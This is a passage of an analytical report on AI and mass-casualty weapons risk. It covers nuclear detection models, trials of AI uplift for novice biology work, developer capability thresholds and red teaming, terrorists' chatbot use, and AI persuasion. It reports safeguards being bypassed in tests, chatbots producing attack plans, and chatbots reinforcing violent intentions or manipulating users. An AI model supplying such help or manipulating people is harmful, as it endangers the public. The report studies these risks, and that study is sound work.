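AI accounts for less of the 76% than the scenario's name suggests. Faster AI progress alone raises the chance from 16% to 33%. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that governments will notice their advantage and act on it. Allison and Herzog chose the fourfold limit to represent two or three extra states starting programmes, and they acknowledge that they based it on plausibility, not precedent. They report that if the rate could rise sixfold instead of twofold, the ten-year risk would more than double at every speed of AI progress. This is hard to reconcile with the Limited AI scenario, where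 the temptation makes no difference.

The starting rate is also a judgement. It is a 0.5% chance per year that each of about ten capable states begins a secret programme, or about 0.05 programmes a year in total. Allison and Herzog compare this with the programmes discovered since 1991, which suggest a rate of 0.06 a year, excluding those that began before then. The figures are close, but the historical count misses any programme that nobody found.

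The ceiling matters even more to the argument about material. Allison and Herzog tried values from 100 to 140 and found that the risk changed by about 40% across that range. All these values are far above the detection score, which ends at 59, so hiding can always overtake detection eventually. A sceptic who thinks material is the decisive obstacle would choose a much lower ceiling. With a ceiling of 40, hiding could never overtake detection, and the same formulas give a ten-year risk below 1% however fast AI improves. The model can be used to work out what follows from either view, but not to determine which is right.

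The main text's claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI improves fastest looks wrong. In that scenario, the chance of detection stays near its minimum for most of the decade, so the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from about 90% to about 85%. By the model's formula, that lowers the risk by roughly 6%. The appendix gives a more believable figure, with the risk rising by about a quarter when the minimum falls from 25% to 5%.

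Finally, a programme that goes undetected can still fail to produce a bomb. The model has no term for failures caused by bad management or poor engineering, which Montgomery considers common. Allison and Herzog present their work as a way to organise thinking about the problem, not as a forecast, and it is more useful for comparing policies than for its percentages. In their simulations, a large early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk under Limited AI but barely reduces it under Transformative AI, unless the investment also deters states that would otherwise have joined in. When AI is improving quickly, upgrading detection two years sooner helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

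### AI for the inspectors

Some of those upgrades would themselves use AI. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and some can detect the heat from a nuclear plant. Analysts cannot look closely at every image, so they use AI to pick out the ones worth checking. Early trials that combined AI with heat images showed promise, according to Allison and Herzog, but states disguise their facilities and fully automatic detection remains difficult.

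Other uses are further along. The organisation that monitors for nuclear explosions uses machine learning to distinguish them from earthquakes, and intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade and shipping records. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring, where software can flag unusual events in hours of camera footage. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, expects AI to search scientific journals too. In New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*, he suggests looking for changes in who works with whom, or for scientists who stop publishing without explanation. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did this without AI in 1942, when he noticed that foreign scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to warn of a secret bomb project.

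The results so far are mixed. In one trial that Montgomery describes, researchers used machine learning to search news articles for signs of weapons programmes, and the system missed known risks. He thinks useful systems will have to be designed for the job, since ready-made ones are unlikely to work well.

Even an accurate detection system would produce mostly false alarms, because secret nuclear plants are so rare. As an invented example, suppose one of 10,000 industrial sites is a secret plant. A system that recognises it 90% of the time and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent sites would produce about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The system could still be very helpful, because analysts would have about 100 sites to examine instead of 10,000, but an alarm would be a poor basis for accusing a government.

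An accusation also needs reasons that other governments can check. Global Security Review reports that states have been reluctant to let the IAEA use public data or algorithms whose workings nobody can explain, and an unexplained alarm could damage trust in the whole inspection system. Experts who met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 began a process that has since produced seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security. One of them is that although AI may greatly improve monitoring, it must not weaken existing standards for explaining a finding and showing where the data came from (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*).

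A government hiding nuclear facilities will also adapt. Montgomery points out that it learns from satellite discoveries which kinds of facility are easy to spot, and that it can use AI to make fake images and false reports as cover.

AI could also help protect nuclear material from thieves. *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes Herzog's proposal for a six-month trial in which the United States and China would test whether AI can improve security at civilian nuclear sites. Both countries have an interest in keeping material away from terrorists, so they may find it easier to cooperate on this than on monitoring each other.

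The inspectors' biggest disadvantage may be how slowly they can change their methods. Anyone can start using a new commercial model on the day it comes out. An inspection agency must first show that a tool works, protect its members' commercial secrets and persuade governments that the tool does not intrude on their sovereignty. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms may go unused for years. They suggest that small groups of willing states try new tools first, so that the IAEA can learn from the results before it asks other states to accept them.

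## What have tests shown about chemical and biological weapons?

Most public research on AI uplift concerns biological weapons, with less on chemical weapons. One reason is that microbes and chemicals are less tightly controlled than nuclear material, since universities, hospitals and ordinary companies work with them every day. Lack of skill is therefore a larger part of what stops an attacker, and AI might supply some of that skill.

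The other reason is that researchers can test part of the work. Many of the skills needed to make a biological weapon are also used every day in medical research, so researchers can ask volunteers to make something harmless in an ordinary laboratory and compare how far they get with and without AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that chemical weapons get less attention from testers. For example, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it did no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons, although it monitors for chemical misuse and blocks some content. The findings from biology may not apply to chemistry.

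### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

One famous early warning came from chemistry and involved no chatbot. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company described an experiment with software that proposes new medicines and normally steers away from toxic ones. They made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

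The usual objection is that a list of candidate molecules is not a weapon. The ratings were predictions, and the researchers made none of them. To use the list, someone would have to find out which predictions were right, make the substance without being poisoned or caught, and find a way to harm people with it. Deadly chemicals were known long before 2022, and an attacker who cannot make the known ones would gain little from thousands more. A state with its own chemists could do more with such a list.

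The objection also applies to biology, where AI-generated designs often fail and people have to test them to find the ones that work. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that testing a batch of AI designs is much quicker than creating designs by hand, so the tools can speed up research even when most of their designs fail.

Design tools have improved since 2022. Researchers have used one to generate from scratch a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Developers are also adding chat interfaces so that people without training can operate specialist software in plain language. How much this helps novices is unclear because hardly anyone has studied it. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

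### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers use knowledge tests, expert red teaming, written planning studies and laboratory trials to find out whether AI would help a novice. Knowledge tests provide the weakest evidence and laboratory trials provide the strongest.

In a knowledge test, researchers compare a model's score with that of human experts. These tests are cheap, and developers can repeat them for every new model to track progress. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on a test of practical problem-solving in virology. But experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. A high score therefore shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner could obtain it.

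Expert red teaming comes closer to real use. Specialists spend hours or days asking a model for help with a worrying project, then judge how useful the help was. They can spot a fatal flaw in an otherwise impressive plan, which a multiple-choice test would not reveal. But their judgment is still the opinion of a few people, and there is often no comparison group.

Written planning studies compare participants who get AI with participants who get only the internet, and graders mark the plans they write or the problems they solve. Early studies found small effects or none, but one that Anthropic ran in 2025 found that AI gave substantial help. Many of these studies were tiny, some with only eight to ten participants, and none could show whether a person who wrote a good plan could carry it out.

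Laboratory trials directly test whether AI helps people do the physical work. They are expensive, and so slow that the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear. Organisers also usually provide the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. Until 2026, the public trials were very small. The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, compared complete beginners who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with others who had only the internet, but it had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

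This ranking applies to novices. A trial with beginners is very weak evidence of whether AI could replace a world-class specialist. The best evidence on that question may come from experts who examine the model's work.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial so far. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some of the science despite their lack of laboratory experience.

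An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to work without it. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and videos. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. This let researchers measure the models' abilities with less interference from their safeguards. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

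Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that used skills that also matter for more dangerous work. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The team had registered its main outcome in advance, so it could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

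That main outcome was completing all three of the core tasks.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed that task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main outcome, the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is 0.79, which would mean that AI made people slightly less likely to succeed. But that figure is based on nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

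Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The work proved far harder than expected, and having so few successes greatly reduced the trial's power to detect a difference. It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would probably still have detected an effect as large as the experts predicted, so its result counts against their forecasts.

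The other results slightly favored the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. On the task with the clearest difference, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and the gap became significant when the team counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

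After seeing the data, the team combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The team concluded that a factor above 2.6 is unlikely. This limit applies to one task, and a real project has many stages. If AI made each of five independent stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. But the stages are not independent when the same capable people tend to get through all of them, and the team's estimate for finishing the three core tasks was only 1.3.

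#### Why AI did not help more

The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact details. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about as likely to request the right ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video may convey tacit knowledge better than a written answer. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

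Some of the shortfall may have come from the users. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. But on the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did no better, so more use alone would probably not have solved the problem.

#### What the trial leaves open

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants attempt separate tasks instead of one continuous project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants faced limits that a determined attacker would not. They could work no more than four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had only eight weeks.

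The more important limitation is that participants did most of the work with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Later models are much better, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in two months, but it cannot show whether the models of late 2026 would.

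The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, helped pay for the trial, and its representative sat on the advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the registered outcome and blind assessment left little room for bias in how the team judged success.

### Better answers on a screen

Models of the same generation helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

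The overall figure of about fourfold may exaggerate the gain. The largest improvement on any single set was also about fourfold, and an average is normally lower than the largest value in it. The overall figure may therefore be a ratio of odds. A rise in accuracy from 20% to 50%, for instance, quadruples the odds of a correct answer but makes people only 2.5 times as accurate.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

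Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and found that the models often did better than the novices using them. In those cases, a novice could have scored higher on the written test by copying the model's answers, but in a laboratory someone would still have to carry out the procedure.

Hands-on skill probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies, but the laboratory trial was also much less able to detect an effect, and the two studies used different problems.

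The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in the same month as both studies and does not include their results. It concludes that AI can provide detailed information relevant to these weapons and can lower the barrier of expertise, but that it remains very uncertain how much this adds to the actual risk. It describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. The newest studies it considered suggested that AI helps substantially more than the internet alone, and it calls for larger studies to confirm this. It mentions one, jointly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet published results. This was presumably the trial with 153 novices. If so, the larger study did not confirm a substantial effect, at least for physical work.

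The report also notes that most evaluations examine one AI system at a time, while an attacker might combine several, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), however, cites a recent consensus among international experts that AI is already lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The expertise needed can fall and still be high, as it evidently was for the novices in Cambridge.

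### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies test their models before release, so their findings are more current than those of academic trials. They compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
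- A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of that kind, so that a well-resourced team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. This does not necessarily mean that tests confirmed the model had reached the lower threshold. In July, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Opus 5 passed that threshold, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards to some models in 2025 without definitive evidence that they were needed.

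Anthropic was more direct about Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. It judged that this model has the lower capability and could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. This does not contradict the Cambridge result, because the model is more than a year newer than most of those in the trial, and a company can reasonably act on a danger before anyone has measured it in a laboratory.

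It has become harder to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In June 2026 *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, concluded that the model had not, but called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model. The public can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos.

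The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. That is harder than helping a team, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The company's description of Mythos 5 without safeguards seems closer to the old wording than to the new.

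#### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models' system cards in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's card that show the model saves a great deal of time but has poor judgement. Teams used it on two demanding research scenarios and had 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the teams worked about 7.5 times as fast as they could have alone.

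Yet no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic calls these failures of judgement "subtle yet pervasive". The time savings are also less certain than they seem, because they are based on graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, and no team did the same work without it.

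Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses that limit these models, and doubts that Anthropic's method would reveal this in advance.

His doubt is reasonable, because the decision depends heavily on those weaknesses. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, concludes that Anthropic relied mostly on red teaming by people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Automated tests are now of little help in deciding whether a model crosses the threshold. Claude Opus 5 reached the level Anthropic considers notable on most of them, but the company still placed it below the threshold, partly because of other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger.

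A red-teaming exercise also tests a model with the software and users available at the time. The teams that worked with Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model. Better tools could make the same model more capable months after its test, with no new release to prompt another test. Frequent testing reduces this problem. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a jump in capability might go unnoticed for only a few months, provided the next exercise could detect it.

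Outside its tests, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Experts still disagree about whether AI mostly helps beginners or makes experienced people more efficient. Trials with beginners could miss much of the help AI gives trained scientists, who are better able to recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

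## Would terrorists choose AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction?

The danger from a model that could help make a biological weapon depends partly on whether anyone who has the model also wants the weapon. Laboratory trials don't test this, because researchers tell the volunteers what to make. Terrorists mostly choose guns and bombs, which accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026.

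### Why terrorists prefer familiar weapons

Many terrorism researchers doubt the gravest warnings about AI because of how armed groups work. Most groups are short of money and trained people, and the police or an army is usually looking for them. If a weapon fails, a group can lose members, hiding places and its standing with supporters. Long experiments also give informers and investigators more time to discover the work. Groups therefore tend to want weapons that are cheap, simple, easy to get and known to work. Even their most shocking innovations often combine old methods, as when the September 11 attackers combined hijacking with suicide attack.

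Weapons of mass destruction have almost none of these qualities. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has never shown that it could use such weapons in a serious attack. CSIS adds that most terrorist organisations have had limited interest in using disease to kill on a large scale.

AI itself is cheap, easy to get and simple to use, so the argument implies that terrorists will use it, but mostly for things they already do. Islamic State, for example, has given its supporters a guide to AI tools and trained some of them in person, but has used AI mostly for propaganda. CSIS expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", mattering most in areas such as propaganda, recruitment and fraud, and making less skilled attackers modestly more competent.

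Sceptics also point out that many of the more dramatic predictions remain hypothetical. They know of no group that has used a chatbot to invent a new kind of weapon. A chatbot's mistakes could kill someone handling explosives, and records of the conversation could help the police.

Worrying about the wrong threat also diverts governments' limited money and attention from real ones. Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI. His example is a House Intelligence Committee report, released in August 2026 before the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, that warned of "black swan" AI risks (rare, unexpected events with extreme consequences).

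But September 11 also shows the limits of the sceptics' argument. Someone who expected terrorists to stick to familiar methods would have been right, but would not have foreseen an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people.

### Help with ordinary attacks

If terrorists prefer guns and bombs, AI companies may be concentrating on preventing the wrong kind of help. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues this in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026). He points out that the companies have hired specialists in CBRN weapons, funded outside work on them and discussed them repeatedly in their risk reports. He sees far less effort to prevent conventional attacks, which kill thousands of people every year, and wants companies to treat the two threats as similarly important.

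Brobst argues that better information can make an ordinary attack much deadlier. He compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed a few people, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. The comparison is suggestive, but the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly from military training, which gave them practice as well as information. In his other example, the 2015 Paris attacks, the attackers were a trained team backed by an organisation. AI might supply some of the planning for such an attack, but it could not easily replace the people.

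Recent tests suggest that chatbots' safeguards against this kind of help have gaps. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, reports that common chatbots produced viable attack plans in covert tests. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. These tests examined what models will provide, but not how many terrorists would ask or how much AI would improve their plans.

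### Attackers who consulted chatbots

There are now a few real cases. They show that attackers consult chatbots, but provide much less evidence about whether the answers mattered.

In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. According to Breaking Defense, law enforcement described this as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The man died at the scene, so there was no criminal trial to test that account. The police account is good evidence that he used ChatGPT, but he was a serving special forces soldier and may well have been able to build the device without it.

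In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. According to press reports cited by CSIS, it alleges that the main accused had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch and used both YouTube and ChatGPT for technical information. These allegations are not court findings, and even if they are true, they do not establish how much ChatGPT added to what the accused learned from YouTube. In the trial with 153 novices, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

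The third case is weaker evidence of technical help. Breaking Defense reports that the attacker in a deadly Canadian school shooting in February 2026 "allegedly consulted ChatGPT" beforehand, but this does not establish that the answers contributed to the attack. A shooting also usually takes less technical knowledge than a bombing. Any encouragement from a chatbot would be a separate issue from technical help.

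The best evidence that an organised group has used AI for more than propaganda concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told Antonia Juelich that they had begun using AI years earlier. Breaking Defense cites a recent study, probably the same research, which found that Boko Haram used AI to plan attacks and solve problems with weapons. Former members know things that outsiders do not, but they may misremember or exaggerate, and they cannot easily say how an attack would have gone without AI.

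None of these attacks involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The closest case is the work of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked from using Claude, but that work was not an attack.

The public record could understate or overstate how much AI helps attackers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no records with an AI company, so investigators may miss some cases. But as chatbots become as common as search engines, more attackers will have used one for something, and that use alone will be weaker evidence that AI contributed to an attack. To show that AI mattered, investigators would need to know what the attacker learned from it, whether the attacker used that information, and whether it was readily available elsewhere.

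### Aum Shinrikyo and the rare exceptions

Aum Shinrikyo is the standard counterexample to the claim that terrorists don't want weapons of mass destruction. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. The cult had money, land and laboratories, and it recruited science graduates to work in them. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. It had more success with nerve agent, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. It used nerve agent again on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when it expected a police raid.

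Sceptics can also point out that Aum, a wealthy cult with trained chemists, killed 13 people in Tokyo, while a few men with a truck bomb killed 168 in Oklahoma City a month later. But Aum wanted to kill far more people, and lack of skill was one of the things that stopped it. A similar group today would have AI as a technical adviser, and members with enough training to use its advice. Their training matters because AI may help trained people more than it helps beginners.

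The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, show how terrorists' choice of weapons might change. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, he used what he knew, as most attackers do, because he worked with anthrax routinely, though it was unfamiliar to almost everyone else. AI could make difficult methods seem more familiar to other people too, so attackers who prefer easy weapons may not always choose guns and bombs.

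This exposes a weakness in the argument from past behaviour. The 80% figure does not distinguish groups that never wanted a biological weapon from groups that wanted one but thought the work hopeless. Better technical help would make little difference to the first kind but could lead the second to try. Nobody has good data on how many groups there are of each kind, partly because a group that gives up early leaves little evidence.

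The strongest reason to worry about rare exceptions is that one of them could do more harm than all the ordinary attacks combined. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of three factors: how often people attempt an attack, what fraction of attempts succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. The numbers below are invented.

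| | Ordinary attacks | Mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in ten years | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 1% |
| Deaths from each success | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths in ten years | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The single attempt with a mass-casualty weapon would almost certainly fail, yet it accounts for two-thirds of the expected deaths. If AI raised its chance of success from 1% to 2%, expected deaths would rise by 10,000, compared with 1,000 if AI raised the success rate of ordinary attacks from 50% to 60%. On these numbers, AI companies are right to concentrate on mass-casualty weapons.

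But the conclusion depends heavily on the 1% estimate. If the true chance were 0.1%, doubling it would add only 1,000 expected deaths, as many as the improvement in ordinary attacks would add. Brobst's case for giving the two similar priority would then look much stronger. So the dispute is partly about small probabilities that nobody can measure directly.

On these numbers, a group that cared only about the average number of deaths would choose the mass-casualty weapon, with 10,000 expected deaths per attempt against 5 for an ordinary attack. But the attempt would also have a 99% chance of killing nobody, and the group might be caught before it could try anything else. Most groups want publicity, supporters and a future, so an ordinary attack makes more sense for them. A cult that expects the end of the world may not care about any of those things.

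*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that an increase in wars that aren't between great powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This conclusion is most certain for the effect on the success rate. According to the paper, AI's help with planning would likely contribute, but the role of AI's help with coordinating people is less certain. The paper adds that the true effect could be lower or much higher than its estimate, especially for biological attacks.

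One response to such uncertainty is to rely on what has happened before. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who observed that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a bigger one. The paper proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine possible catastrophes so that they can assign probabilities to them. The danger is that a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

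Pricing each story might help control that. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers' estimates could still be badly wrong, but they would be explicit enough for critics to challenge.

Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of AI, expect both predictions of pandemonium and naive optimism to prove wrong. They point out that al-Qaeda and Islamic State are now highly decentralised and inspire many attackers who act on their own. Tools that make planning easier are especially useful to such people. Their analysis supports CSIS's expectation of gradual change, but it also means that more people could attempt an attack without an organisation to restrain them.

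### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The computer scientist Stephen Casper co-wrote it, as did Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members.

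In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that the paper defines a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over a billion dollars' worth of damage. He said that some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. The casualty threshold is far below the million deaths in the invented example, and conventional bombs have passed it many times. The Tokyo subway attack, which killed 13 people, would qualify only if enough of the injuries counted as serious.

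The paper's starting point is that AI developers, in reports on their models, and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. These judgements are informed, and some follow extensive testing, but they are mainly evidence about what models can do, not about whether any terrorist group intends to use one. Juelich's interviews are closer to evidence of intent, although they concern a group that fights mostly with conventional weapons.

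Casper and his co-authors then examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute throughout a model's life. It makes sense to include all three. The developer of a closed model, which runs on the company's own computers, can change its safeguards after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it once it is published, so the most important decision is whether to publish it at all. Governments can decide what developers must test and report before releasing either kind.

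Distributors, which include the websites where people share and download models, receive less attention than the other two. CSIS found 368,944 text-generating models on one such site, Hugging Face, in May 2026. That number makes the problem look bigger than it is, since a terrorist would gain little from thousands of weak models. The danger depends on how good the best ones are, and CSIS thinks the newest are probably not far behind those of the large AI companies.

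The Belfer Center paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack. Casper told Pazzanese that the ways AI might cause great harm are fairly predictable, since companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Casper also said that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

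The second expectation is useful because it suggests where to act, but the version Casper gave in the interview would be hard to disprove. It rules out only the use of well-safeguarded closed models. If a terrorist used one of those in a major attack, many people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. A fair test would need a standard for good safeguards that people agreed on before the attack.

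The first could miss the attack Brobst thinks most likely. A conventional bombing planned with a chatbot could easily cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, yet it would not be a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Investigators would also have to decide how much AI must contribute before they call an attack "AI-enabled". That can be hard even when investigators know the attacker used a chatbot, as in the Las Vegas and Delhi cases.

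Casper hopes the paper will help prevent a first attack or, failing that, make the debate afterwards quicker and better informed, so that there isn't a second or third. That debate would depend heavily on records of what the attacker asked and what the model answered. A company can keep those records for a closed model, but there may be none if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer and then destroyed the computer.

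## Can AI systems persuade people to do serious harm?

Investigators allege that the Las Vegas and Delhi bombers used ChatGPT for technical information. A chatbot might also affect whether someone wants to attack. If AI systems could talk people into doing serious harm, a plotter or a misaligned AI system could find willing helpers much more easily.

Large experiments show that a short conversation with an AI system can change people's opinions and get some of them to sign a petition or give to charity. Nobody has run such an experiment on dangerous acts, because it would be unethical. The evidence on violence comes from a few court cases, most of them unresolved.

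### Reasons, manipulation and reinforcement

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, which they are free to consider and reject. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting the facts. Both differ from coercion, which forcibly restricts people's choices.

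In cases of violence involving chatbots, the chatbot often reinforces what someone already intends to do rather than persuading them to do it. It agrees with them, praises them or tells them not to worry. Nobody has to intend the result, since companies generally design chatbots to be agreeable.

Whether a chatbot persuades someone from scratch or reinforces an existing plan affects how much of the harm to attribute to AI. As with technical uplift, this depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Someone persuaded from scratch would not have acted without the chatbot, whereas someone who already had a plan might have gone ahead anyway. Many of the experiments included people who already agreed with the AI's position, but none set out to study people who were planning something dangerous, so they provide little direct evidence of how a chatbot might reinforce a violent plan.

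### How far conversations change opinions

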